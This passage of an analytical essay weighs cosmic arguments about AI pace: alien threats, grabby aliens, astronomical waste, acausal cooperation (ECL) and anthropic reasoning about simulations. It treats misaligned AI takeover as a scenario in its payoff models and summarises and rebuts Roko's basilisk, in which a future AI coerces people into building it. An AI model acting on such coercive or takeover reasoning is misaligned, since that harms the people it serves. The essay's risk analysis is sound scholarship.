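If *D* is 1,000 and *p* is 1%, a strike saves the aliens an expected 10 units. But suppose the strike also carries a 2% risk of revealing their position to a third civilisation, which then destroys them. That risk adds an expected loss of 20 units, so they should not strike. Naudé mentions the danger of exposure but leaves it out of the payoffs.

PBS Wisconsin's *Dark Forest* reaches the same grim conclusion by treating the harm from ignoring or answering another civilisation as potentially infinite. But a strike might also reveal the attacker and lead to its destruction. If destruction is infinitely bad, the harm from striking is potentially infinite too, and comparing the two doesn't show which choice is better.

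Even if aliens would strike first, the game is a poor argument for developing AI faster. They strike because Earth might become dangerous, and a rapidly self-improving AI makes that more likely. Naudé also recommends that we avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to accelerate. He admits that superintelligences may prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another, and that fear of them may reflect human evolution more than anything about alien minds.

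Naudé's second reason for speed is competition for space. Natural selection may favour civilisations that expand, and those that don't expand may lose resources to them and eventually be overrun. The urgency depends on when we would meet expanding civilisations.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed estimate. It models *grabby* civilisations, which spread quickly, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model's three parameters are how often such civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how many *hard steps* lie between lifeless matter and a grabby civilisation. A hard step is one that would typically take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one.

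If a civilisation can appear only after *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Hanson and colleagues take *n* = 6 as their middle estimate. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth would then be a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Many small stars last far longer than the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all civilisations should appear long after ours. Grabby aliens would explain why we are so early, because no new civilisation can appear once they have filled the universe. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before then.

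The empty sky also suggests that grabby civilisations spread at close to the speed of light, because we should see the regions of slower ones from far away. Fast ones arrive soon after the first light from them, so few observers see them coming. From all this, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

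The Center on Long-Term Risk rebuilt the model and found that the result depends heavily on how one reasons from one's own existence. On the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers of some kind who actually exist. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use this rule, but in the new model, someone who follows it should be about 85% confident that we will never meet grabby aliens. On the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were drawn from all the observers who might exist, which favours theories with many observers like us. Someone who follows that rule should be almost certain that grabby aliens lie within our future reach. The Center also attributes part of the puzzle about our earliness to Hanson and colleagues switching comparison groups. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing us with life on planets like Earth, but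 then call us early compared with life on all planets.

Another weak point is the assumption that we would see the expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without changing the sky enough for us to notice. Hanson and colleagues allow for this and say that the expansion speed could then be lower.

Whichever model is right, expanding aliens are unlikely to arrive soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds a negligible chance of seeing or meeting a grabby civilisation in the next thousand years. A two-year delay is one hundred-millionth of a 200-million-year wait. Naudé's argument would be more urgent if a quiet, hostile civilisation were hiding nearby. But Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations would have to turn grabby for us to expect even one other quiet civilisation in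 the whole history of our galaxy.

Naudé also suggests that aliens could attack by broadcasting computer code that takes over whoever downloads it. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate, which its source calls "non-robust", of a 0.1 to 0.2% chance that the search for alien signals directly causes human extinction in the next 1,000 years. Spread evenly, that is 2 to 4 in a million for any two years. Delaying AI would add to this danger only if more advanced AI would have caught the message, but it might instead run the code.

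### What two years of delay would lose

Another argument for speed doesn't depend on hostile aliens. Every year that humanity stays on Earth, stars burn out unused and galaxies recede beyond our reach. In a 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom estimated that for each century we delay settling our local supercluster, we lose the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, most of them digital. Counting only biological people, he put the loss at no less than 10¹⁴ lives per second. At the higher rate, a two-year delay would lose about 2 × 10³⁶ potential lives.

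A two-year delay would lose only about 4 parts in 10 billion of the volume of space we can reach. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, calculates that a civilisation starting 5 billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times as much space as we can, and that one starting 10 billion years from now will reach only 15% as much. Both figures imply a loss of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable volume per year. A star like the Sun, with some 5 billion years left, loses the same fraction of its remaining life each year.

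Competition makes the loss somewhat larger. Suppose we and our alien neighbours expand at the same speed and would meet in 500 million years. If we start two years late, the boundary between us moves towards us by at most one light year. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we lose about 6 billionths of our territory.

Both ways of stating the loss are correct, but the proportion is more useful for deciding how fast to go, because the benefits of delay also grow with the size of the future. A delay that raises the chance that humanity settles space well by one percentage point gains 0.01 of the whole future and loses 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it, so the gain is 25 million times the loss. Bostrom likewise concluded from his figures in 2003 that someone who cares about all those lives should put safety far ahead of speed.

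The panel can point out to its witness that if the 10⁹ units are the space lost to a two-year delay, the whole future must be worth 2.5 × 10¹⁸ units. The delay is then worthwhile if it raises the probability of a good future by at least 4 in 10 billion. The witness can escape this objection only by claiming that the delay risks losing the whole future, as Bostrom fears would happen if a moratorium never ended.

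### If aliens would settle the space anyway

So far the calculation assumes that any space we don't settle stays empty. Finnveden tested this by simulating how civilisations might spread at 80% of the speed of light, weighting possible worlds consistently with the self-indication assumption. On average, humanity would be first to reach about 5% of the space within its range. If we never came, aliens would eventually take 64% of that 5%, and the other 36% would stay empty. Under other assumptions, the aliens' share ranges from about 50 to 80%.

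The value of surviving to settle space is then

*s* × *p* × (*v* − *q* × *a*),

where *s* is the volume we would get, *p* the chance that we survive to claim it, *v* the value of each unit of space in our hands, *a* its value in alien hands, and *q* the share that aliens would otherwise take. With *q* at 0.64, if alien civilisations are as valuable as ours, survival is worth only 36% of what it would be if they had no value. If they are half as valuable, the figure is 68%. If they are as bad as we are good, survival is worth 164%, because we would be keeping them out.

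Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* rounds the empty share to a third and adds that intelligence might evolve on Earth again if humans died out. If the chance of it not evolving again is only one third, about a tenth of the space would stay empty after human extinction. This further reduction does not apply to a moratorium, because humans would still be alive.

This change does not alter the panel's verdict. If the witness's loss comes from never settling space, and aliens would use the space as well as we would, the expected loss falls from 1,000 units to 360, which is still far more than 1.

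The effect on safety is greater. A misaligned superintelligence would probably settle space too, keeping aliens out and perhaps creating nothing of value. Let *m* be the probability of that outcome if we launch. On these cosmic grounds alone, launching beats never launching only if

(1 − *m*) × *v* > *q* × *a*.

If nobody else wants the space, launching is better at any risk below 100%. That limit falls to 36% if aliens would use the space as well as we would.

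Replacement by aliens therefore reduces the loss from a permanent halt but not from misaligned AI. Suppose a delay would cut *m* from 10% to 9%. If space would otherwise stay empty, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that humanity never launches by less than 1.1 percentage points. If equally valuable aliens would replace us, that limit rises to 3.7 points. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* similarly concludes that if most space will be filled anyway and aliens would use it about as well as we would, ensuring that humanity expands matters less than ensuring that whatever expands from Earth is aligned. The essay also suggests giving early AI systems a preference against settling space, so that a misaligned one would leave it to others.

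How much of this to believe depends on how common aliens are and what they value. The essay quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks one could reasonably put a 90% chance on aliens settling the star systems we would otherwise have settled. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, replied that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If Ord is right, *q* is close to zero and a permanent halt would lose nearly the whole future. As for values, humans may be unusually compassionate for an animal, but we have only our own species to judge by.

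### Which way each argument points

| Premise | Mechanism | Direction | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators end worlds that run ancestor simulations (Greene) | Superintelligence brings the technology closer | Delay | A superintelligence that enforces a ban on such simulations better than humans can |
| Simulators study how superintelligence arises (Miller and Turchin) | The run may end once they have their answer | Delay, weakly | Simulators who abandon runs that stall |
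| Most lives like ours are in short simulations (Tomasik) | Near-term effects occur in every copy, far-future effects only in the real world | Whichever is better in the near term; delay in the panel's example | Near-term benefits of faster AI, such as medicine, that outweigh its near-term risks |
| Hostile alien AI exists (Naudé) | We need our own superintelligence for defence | Speed | Aliens who strike because we are advancing fast |
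| Unsettled space is going to waste (Bostrom) | Stars burn out and galaxies move out of reach | Speed, very slightly | A delay that makes a good future more likely by more than about 4 in 10 billion |
| Aliens would settle most of our space without us (Finnveden) | A permanent halt costs less, while misaligned AI costs as much as before | Delay, if it improves alignment | Aliens whose civilisations do more harm than good |

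## What acausal influence would imply about speed

Simulators could switch off our world and aliens could take the space around it, but some philosophers think our choices also matter because of agents who can never affect us or be affected by us. Similarly, Greene's programmer, Margaret, could not make her copies do anything, but she could infer their decisions from her own. This is *acausal influence*, in which one agent's choice is evidence about, or logically tied to, another's choice without causing it. If distant civilisations stand in this relation to us, a decision about AI on Earth is evidence about many similar decisions elsewhere.

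### A dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose you and a near-copy of yourself sit in separate rooms. Each of you can keep $1 or give it up so that the experimenter pays the other $3. Your winnings depend on both choices:

| | Your copy gives | Your copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | $3 | $0 |
| **You keep** | $4 | $1 |

You end up $1 richer by keeping, whatever the copy does. But the copy thinks as you do, so suppose there is a 90% chance that it gives if you give and a 10% chance that it gives if you keep. The expected value is then 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 for giving and $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.30 for keeping.

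Evidential decision theorists accept this calculation and give the dollar. Causal decision theorists object that your choice can't change what the copy does. They use the same probability, *p*, that the copy gives whether you give or keep. Keeping the dollar is then worth 1 + 3*p* and giving it is worth 3*p*, so they keep it. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, explains that both camps maximise expected value and disagree only about which probabilities to use. Evidential theorists use the probability of the outcome given that you perform the act, and causal theorists use the probability that the act would bring the outcome about.

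More philosophers support causal decision theory than evidential decision theory. Critics of the causal theory point out that evidential reasoners end up richer in games like this one. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) replies that this shows little, because for almost any two theories one can invent cases that favor either one. He describes a case in which evidential reasoners predictably do worse.

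Evidential reasoners also face a well-known problem in which smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Choosing to smoke is then evidence of cancer, so an evidential reasoner should apparently abstain, even though abstaining protects nobody. The usual defence is that you already have evidence of the gene from your desire to smoke, and acting on that desire adds none. This is a good reply, but it also limits acausal influence, because the more you know about what another agent will do, the less evidence your own choice adds.

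### Cooperation across a large universe

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld therefore expects acausal influence to matter little between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another. Rival AI companies, for example, can watch each other and negotiate. The paper instead introduced a proposal to serve the values of distant agents who reason as we do, because our doing so is evidence that they do the same for us. This idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL).

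The paper starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike each choose, without communicating, between getting $5 themselves and cooperating, which gives $2 to each of the other nineteen. Each person gets $5 if nobody cooperates and 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone does. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating is better if it raises the chance that each of the others cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, a rise of more than 2.5 in a million would be enough.

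Modern cosmology suggests that the universe is vast and perhaps infinite, so it may contain a huge number of agents who reason about such problems roughly as we do. Even a weak correlation between our choices and each of theirs could add up. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. This person could reduce suffering slightly more, for a gain of 1, or build a society rich in art and science, which distant agents would value at 100. Elsewhere, an art lover has filled a world with interesting things and neglected the suffering in it. If each helps with what the other cares about, both do better. The people you help don't have to be able to help you, since your choice may be evidence about others who can. But you gain only if you care about what happens in places you will never reach.

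Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calculates how large the gains would be. One of his models has two kinds of civilisation with equal resources, and the value each achieves in a given place grows with the square root of the resources spent there. A civilisation that spends 100 units on its own values produces √100 = 10. If both kinds split their resources evenly, each gets √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 from two such places, a gain of 41%. The gain shrinks quickly if each kind believes the other is rarer. The best split gains about 5% if each believes the other makes up a quarter of civilisations, and about 0.6% if each believes it makes up a tenth. When returns diminish faster than a square root, as with a logarithm, the gain falls more slowly.

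Cooperation also has a downside. If you make a sacrifice for others' values, that is evidence that distant agents who share your values are making it too, and each of those sacrifices sets your values back. Imagine ten equally common value systems, where each agent can produce either 1 unit for its own values or 5 units split evenly among all ten. Your values get 0.5 units less from each agent who shares them and cooperates, and 0.5 more from each other agent who cooperates. There are nine agents with other values for each one who shares yours, so if your choice is equally good evidence about everyone, your values gain 4.5 units for every 0.5 lost. Cooperating is then the better choice, and it stops being so only if your choice is more than nine times as strong as evidence about agents who share your values as it is about the others.

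The agents must also settle on the same compromise without talking. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution because it is a natural point for them to converge on. This solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get with no deal. But he finds that some agents can sometimes do better by leaving the deal and cooperating among themselves, and that it is unclear what "no deal" means when nobody has bargained.

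### What ECL changes about pace

Finnveden's list of ECL's practical implications contains no advice to hurry or to delay, but three of the items bear on the choice.

One implication is that we should care somewhat less about which values control the future. Suppose factions A and B are competing for influence, and each could instead work on a danger that worries both. If a supporter of A chooses to work on the danger, that is evidence that supporters of B make the same choice on some distant planet where the roles are reversed. Faction A loses a little influence here but gains a little there, and both planets are safer. This would weaken one motive for racing, the fear that a rival's values will prevail. Finnveden thinks the effect is small in practice, because the contests between AI companies, or between the United States and China, are not mainly about values of this kind. He cares more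 about which side is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

ECL also gives us more reason to care how AI built on Earth treats other civilisations, whether it meets them in space or only makes decisions that matter to them. Finnveden's best guess is that ECL multiplies the value of work on this by 1.5 to 10, although his estimate depends on his intuition that we would care a little about alien values even without ECL. This increase favours delay if researchers would use the extra time for this work.

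The third item weakens the case for delay. If our choices are also evidence about what misaligned AIs on distant planets choose, we have some reason to serve their values, and a takeover by a similar AI here would be slightly less bad. An AI that practised ECL might spare humanity, if enough distant agents care about preserving civilisations like ours. Finnveden doubts that human choices are strong evidence about AI choices, and thinks this effect is unlikely to cut the value of preventing misalignment by as much as half.

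Suppose a tenth of the panel's 1 unit from delay comes from AI treating other civilisations better, and the rest from a lower risk of AI takeover. Finnveden's boost raises the 0.1 to somewhere between 0.15 and 1. Halving the value of preventing takeover would cut the 0.9 to 0.45. Delay would be worth between 0.6 units (the smallest boost, with the halving) and 1.9 units (the largest boost, without it). ECL could therefore strengthen or weaken the case for delay, but by far too little to matter against an expected loss of 1,000 units.

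### If other civilisations slow down when we do

A simpler argument would have much larger stakes. If many civilisations reach the point of building superintelligence, and some of them reason about it as we do, our slowing down is evidence that they slow down too. The benefits of our delay would then include the benefits of theirs. No prominent writer on ECL seems to defend this argument, so it is only an illustration here.

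Suppose a million other civilisations face the same decision as the panel, and the panel's decision to delay raises the chance of delay in each by one percentage point. If the panel delays, it should then expect 10,000 more of the others to delay too. If each delay is worth 1 unit, the total benefit, including the panel's own delay, is 10,001 units, which seems to outweigh the witness's 1,000.

It doesn't, because the witness's argument applies on those other worlds as well. Each delay also carries an expected loss of 1,000 units, so the total is

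10,001 × (1 − 1,000) ≈ −10 million.

The number of correlated worlds can change a decision only if it multiplies one side more than the other, since multiplying both sides equally leaves the better option the same. This would happen if, for example, the benefits of delay occurred in every simulated world but only the real one had a far future to lose.

The other civilisations may also be in a different position from ours. One that has finished its safety research, or is about to go to war over AI, might lose by waiting. And if the panel has overlooked something that makes delay harmful, its decision is evidence that thousands of similar panels have made the same mistake.

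### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal argument for speed is *Roko's basilisk*. In 2010, a user of the forum LessWrong called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. The punishment would come too late to change what they had done, but expecting it might have made them work harder. Anyone who understood this would supposedly have to help build the AI as fast as possible. Readers named the idea after the mythical reptile that kills whoever looks at it.

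The argument fails because the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. By the time it could punish anyone, people would already have built it. Punishment could serve a purpose only if their earlier choices had depended on accurately predicting what the AI would do. Nobody today can predict an unbuilt superintelligence that accurately. People can only guess, and their guesses will be the same whether or not the AI later punishes anyone. People who refuse to give in to such threats also remove any reason for making them. The argument also doesn't rule out an AI that punishes those who hurried.

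Threats may matter more between agents who can predict one another well. Treutlein thinks coercion should play no part in evidential cooperation in large worlds, because nobody makes an explicit threat, but he leaves the question open. In his models, if threats determine what happens when there is no deal, an agent can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

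A panel member who thinks causal decision theory is probably right may still have reason to consider acausal influence. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people with even a small credence in evidential decision theory should often act on it, at least if they want to do as much good as possible.

They use a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B is sealed, and you may take B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put ten doses in B if she predicted that you would take only B, and otherwise left it empty. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because that saves one more life whatever B contains. An evidential reasoner takes B alone, because that saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average, which is 8.8 more than the 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1 saved by taking both.

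Suppose you have a credence of 99% in causal decision theory and 1% in evidential decision theory, and weigh their recommendations accordingly. The causal case for taking both boxes has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the evidential case for taking only B has a weight of 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, so you take both. But if other people face the same problem, and your choice is evidence about theirs, the evidential case gets stronger while the causal case doesn't change. If taking only B raises each person's chance of doing the same by one percentage point, 1,025 such people are enough to make the two cases equal. With any more, you should take only B, even though you are 99% sure of causal decision theory.

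MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for weighing decision theories this way. First, our intuitions seem to depend on the stakes. If box A held only a stick of gum, and B might hold a million doses, leaving the gum would seem wise. In a study they helped to run, people were more likely to take one box when evidential decision theory had more at stake. Second, they imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct and costs $5. Refusing to buy it seems reckless when up to ten lives are at stake. Yet under either theory the book is a waste of money, since you could take the right box or boxes and keep the $5. Buying it makes sense only if your uncertainty about the theories matters.

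These are good reasons to give some weight to a theory one doubts. One rival rule is to follow whichever theory seems most probable. But one should presumably also be uncertain about which rule to use, then about how to weigh the rules against each other, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that somebody will solve it.

The Wager also works at absurdly low credences. The paper that presents it cites Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. If that many people faced the same choice, with the same weak correlation, the Wager would favor following evidential decision theory at any credence in it above about 10⁻¹⁵. This resembles the witness's argument, except that the tiny probability is of being wrong about rationality rather than about the world. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, in which supporters of ECL reply to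 common objections, accepts this objection for anyone who is very confident in causal decision theory and follows ECL only because of the Wager. It replies that nobody should be that confident. This is reasonable given how divided philosophers are, and the objection has little force for someone with a credence of 10% or 20% in evidential decision theory.

Another problem is that in an infinite universe, every option seems to save infinitely many lives. MacAskill and colleagues can rank the options by comparing their outcomes within ever larger regions around the person choosing. But that ranking can change if the same people live the same lives in different places.

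A more basic limitation is that the Wager matters to the question of pace only when causal and evidential reasoners disagree, and in the example of a million civilisations both would reject the delay. It also depends on whether distant agents tend to choose as we do. If most tended to do the opposite, evidential reasoners should take both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think that unlikely, and they are probably right about the choice between boxes. But to apply the Wager to AI, the panel would have to know whether distant agents want civilisations like ours to develop it faster or slower.

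### Whether ECL can guide anyone

Critics of ECL doubt that we can know this. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the example of the ten value systems, this is enough to reverse the conclusion. If your choice is only a tenth as strong as evidence about agents with other values as it is about agents who share yours, cooperation gains your values 0.45 for every 0.5 it loses.

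Finnveden has considered the same question for people whose values differ. He notes that the reasoning behind ECL is much the same whatever you value, so people's values may have little effect on how they respond to it. But your choice may mostly provide evidence about people who are especially like you, perhaps including in their values. He settles on at least 10%, close to the point in the example where cooperation stops being worthwhile. The figure for aliens would presumably be lower, since they are less like us than other humans are.

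Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, explains why the correlation might be so narrow. For two agents' decisions to be linked, both must accept evidential decision theory, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. A person's beliefs can depend on mood, or on who happened to present an argument, so even the same person on two different days may not meet these conditions. Buhler concludes that the agents linked to us either share our values, in which case there is nothing to trade, or have values we can't predict. Someone who tries to help them anyway will probably give something up without gaining anything. He wrote this in 2023 and warns that it may not reflect his current views, but the argument is strong.

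DiGiovanni's objection is about how our influence divides between agents who share our values and agents who don't, and a larger universe contains more of both. The defenders' best reply leaves this objection unanswered because it addresses a different worry, that our influence on any single agent is tiny. Oesterheld compares the situation to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains many blue balls. In the same way, a small chance of influencing each of a vast number of agents makes it nearly certain that we influence many.

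Another objection is that these correlations may be subjective. To estimate them, we have to predict what distant civilisations would do if we slowed down and what they would do if we didn't. We can never test the prediction for the option we don't take, and we can't observe what distant civilisations do in either case. Two equally intelligent agents could therefore disagree about how strongly their choices are linked, with no way to prove either wrong. One might decline to cooperate because it expects no response, even though the other would have responded. Very capable agents may converge on the same ways of estimating such links, since they can all check their reasoning against the same mathematics. That gives some hope for cooperation between superintelligences, but it doesn't help a panel of humans who must decide this year.

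Agents who agree about the strength of the link may still disagree about what counts as cooperating. Players in Hofstadter's game had an option labelled as cooperation. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that agents without one could make a general commitment to benefit the values of everyone who takes part, and carry it out however their circumstances allow. The paper favours trying to make future AI systems cooperative, which could benefit many kinds of agent without our knowing exactly what each one wants. It treats this as urgent because we may lose the chance once advanced AI exists. Delay would leave more time for the attempt, but the work could also take effort away from alignment. The general commitment doesn't tell the panel which pace to choose, because a civilisation that wants company might prefer superintelligence on Earth soon, while one that fears a badly built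 rival might prefer that we wait.

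## Putting a probability on a premise that cannot be tested

No observation supports or refutes the witness's estimate of one in a million. The delay breaks even at a probability of one in a billion, so the panel could reverse its verdict by switching to another unsupported estimate below that threshold.

### Refusing to give a number

The panel could decline to give the premise any probability. Many scientists ignore claims that nobody can test, which is practical because people can invent such claims without limit, and a panel that had to weigh them all would never finish. Some philosophers defend a similar policy, including Kaczmarek, who argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* that fully rational agents may ignore outlandish possibilities.

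But the panel still has to rule on the delay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about AI risk, points out that nobody can avoid rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. If the panel imposes the delay, it does what someone who maximises expected value would do with a credence below one in a billion, and if it rejects the delay because of the witness, it acts on a higher credence. The statistician Leonard Savage treated credences as descriptions of such choices. For example, you think rain more likely than snow if you would rather bet on rain for the same prize. On this view, the panel acts on a credence even if it never states one.

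The panel could resist this conclusion either by rejecting the expected-value rule or by holding a range of credences instead of a single one. Either could be reasonable, but the panel would have to defend its choice on grounds other than the premise being untestable.

Calling the probability "epsilon", mathematicians' usual symbol for a very small quantity, doesn't help either. In *Epsilon is not a probability, it's a cop-out*, an online discussion of this habit, one defender uses the word for anything less likely than his having gone insane. People lose touch with reality far more often than one time in a billion, so "epsilon" used this way could be above or below the panel's break-even point.

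### Counting the people you might be

The simulation hypothesis at least comes with an argument that gives it a probability, but that probability depends on whether one follows the self-sampling or the self-indication assumption. To compare the two, we can start, as Bostrom does, with equal credence in his three options: early extinction, no interest in simulations, and a great many simulations. We can then suppose that the same number of unsimulated people live lives like ours under each option, and that the third option adds 999 simulated people for each of them. We can also suppose that if civilisation survives, nine-tenths of all people live later and very differently.

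Under self-sampling, the answer depends on which group you treat yourself as a random member of. If the group contains only people with lives like ours, your existence isn't evidence for any of the three options over the others, and you should be about 33% confident of being simulated. If the group contains everyone who ever lives, a life like yours is ten times as likely under the first option, where nobody lives later. Under self-indication, an option with 1,000 times as many people like you gets 1,000 times the weight.

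| Rule | Relative weight of the three options | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, among people with lives like ours | 1 : 1 : 1 | 33% |
| Self-sampling, among everyone who ever lives | 1 : 0.1 : 0.1 | 8% |
| Self-indication | 1 : 1 : 1,000 | 99.7% |

Each rule has consequences that are hard to accept. With the wider group, self-sampling raises the probability that civilisation dies out early from 33% to 83%, merely because we live early. Under self-indication, if you start with a credence of one in a million in a theory that predicts a billion times as many people like you as its rivals do, you should end up 99.9% sure of it without any astronomical evidence. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule, and no experiment could settle which is right. The panel should therefore calculate the probability under each rule and distrust any conclusion that depends on only one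 of them.

### One per cent of doubt

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *1% Skepticism*, chooses a number less formally, by asking how much he would bet. He is about 99% confident that the world is roughly as it seems, and leaves about 1% for all radically sceptical possibilities combined. He gives about 0.1% each to the possibilities that he is dreaming, that he lives in a simulation so small or short-lived that most of his ordinary beliefs are false, and that he is a *Boltzmann brain*, a copy of a person that forms by chance out of disorganised matter and soon dissolves. He would not be surprised if these estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

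To estimate the chance that he is dreaming, Schwitzgebel starts with his belief that dreams are sketchier than waking life. Some experts disagree, so he gives himself a 20% chance of being wrong. If he is wrong, he thinks there is a 20% chance that he often dreams of ordinary days at the office. Multiplying the two gives a 4% chance that he often has such dreams. Given that 4%, he finds it hard to justify a credence as low as 0.001% that he is dreaming now. He would bet a lot of money that he is awake, but he wouldn't risk his retirement fund to win a dollar.

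He does not treat every strange story this way. He sees no good reason to give even 0.0001% to the idea that aliens removed his brain last night and are feeding it false experiences, because nothing suggests that it happened. Whether there is some positive reason to believe a premise is a better filter than whether it can be tested. The panel can ask the witness for such a reason, such as a respectable theory that implies the premise, and disregard premises that come with none.

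Schwitzgebel also describes how small doubts can affect decisions. One Sunday he couldn't decide between weeding his garden and reading Borges. In his reconstruction, each was worth 3, but most of the value of weeding lay in the future. Allowing a 1% chance that the world was not what it seemed, and might not last, lowered the value of reading to 2.995 and of weeding to 2.980, so he read. On another day he leapt into the air on an empty campus path in case he was dreaming and could fly. He put the chance that he was dreaming at perhaps 0.3%, the value of flying at 100, the value of a failed leap at −0.1, and the expected value of leaping at about 0.05.

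In both cases, the doubt mattered because the options were nearly equal or the experiment was cheap. The panel's options would also be nearly equal if it considered only checkable evidence and small stakes. But with 10⁹ units at stake, a credence of 0.1% would be enough to decide between them, and so would a credence of one in a million. Asking what someone would bet can show that 0.1% is more reasonable than 10%, but not whether one in a million is more reasonable than one in a billion, because nobody has an intuitive sense of bets at such odds.

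### When the argument itself may be wrong

The panel might instead ask analysts to calculate the probability. Their answer would hold only if their argument was sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let *X* be the event in question and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. *X* can happen with *A* true or with *A* false, and these cases don't overlap, so

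P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

Multiplying conditional probabilities, as the panel did for its chain of claims, turns this into

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*),

where the vertical bar means "given". The analysts supply only P(*X* | *A*). The panel has to add the chance that they are mistaken and a fallback probability for *X* in that case.

This can make a tiny probability much larger. If the analysts put the witness's premise at 10⁻¹², the expected loss from delay is 10⁻¹² × 10⁹ = 0.001 units, and the panel can go ahead. But if their argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the fallback is 10⁻⁶, the probability becomes

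(10⁻¹² × 0.99) + (10⁻⁶ × 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁸.

The expected loss is now 10 units, so the panel should reject the delay. Almost all of that loss comes from the possibility that the panel's analysts made a mistake.

A 1% chance that a risk estimate is flawed is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. A risk estimate can fail because its background theory is inadequate, because its model fits the theory or the problem badly, or because the calculation contains a mistake. Someone who is 99% sure that the theory, the model and the calculation are each sound should be only about 97%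 sure of the estimate.

Extremely low estimates therefore deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses how courts should judge dangerous experiments, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure an argument is sound. If the argument had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, this would add 10⁻¹⁸ to the probability of disaster, which is 10²² times the original figure.

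The weak point is the fallback, because with 10⁻¹⁰ in place of 10⁻⁶, the panel's answer would be only 2 × 10⁻¹² and the case for the delay would still hold. Ord and colleagues recommend finding a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. With the original fallback, the panel's probability would then drop to about 10⁻¹⁰ and its expected loss to 0.1 units. Engineers and physicists can often find such arguments. Two arguments about simulators are more likely to share an assumption about consciousness or computing, so the second adds less assurance than it seems to.

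The witness's argument may be flawed too. If it has a 90% chance of being worthless, and the premise has no other support, the probability of the premise falls from one in a million to one in ten million. The expected loss is then still 100 units. The panel would break even only if it were 99.9% sure that the argument was worthless, and the witness could answer by naming a bigger loss.

### Shrinking a wild estimate

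Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks discounts of this kind are usually too small. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argues that the size of the discount should depend on how unreliable an estimate is and how far it lies from what experience suggests.

When Karnofsky was writing, the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate rated each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A single five-star review therefore gave a beer a rating of only 3.78, while a hundred gave it 4.88. Karnofsky treats estimates of value in the same way. He starts with a *prior*, a view of how valuable such actions usually are, and combines it with the new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. If both the prior and the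 estimate's error follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the prior and the estimate are each weighted by one divided by their variance, the square of the standard deviation.

For the panel, the prior might be that policies of this kind are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The witness's calculation gives −1,000, but it is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted estimate is

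(0 × 1 + (−1,000) × 1/1,000²) / (1 + 1/1,000²) ≈ −0.001.

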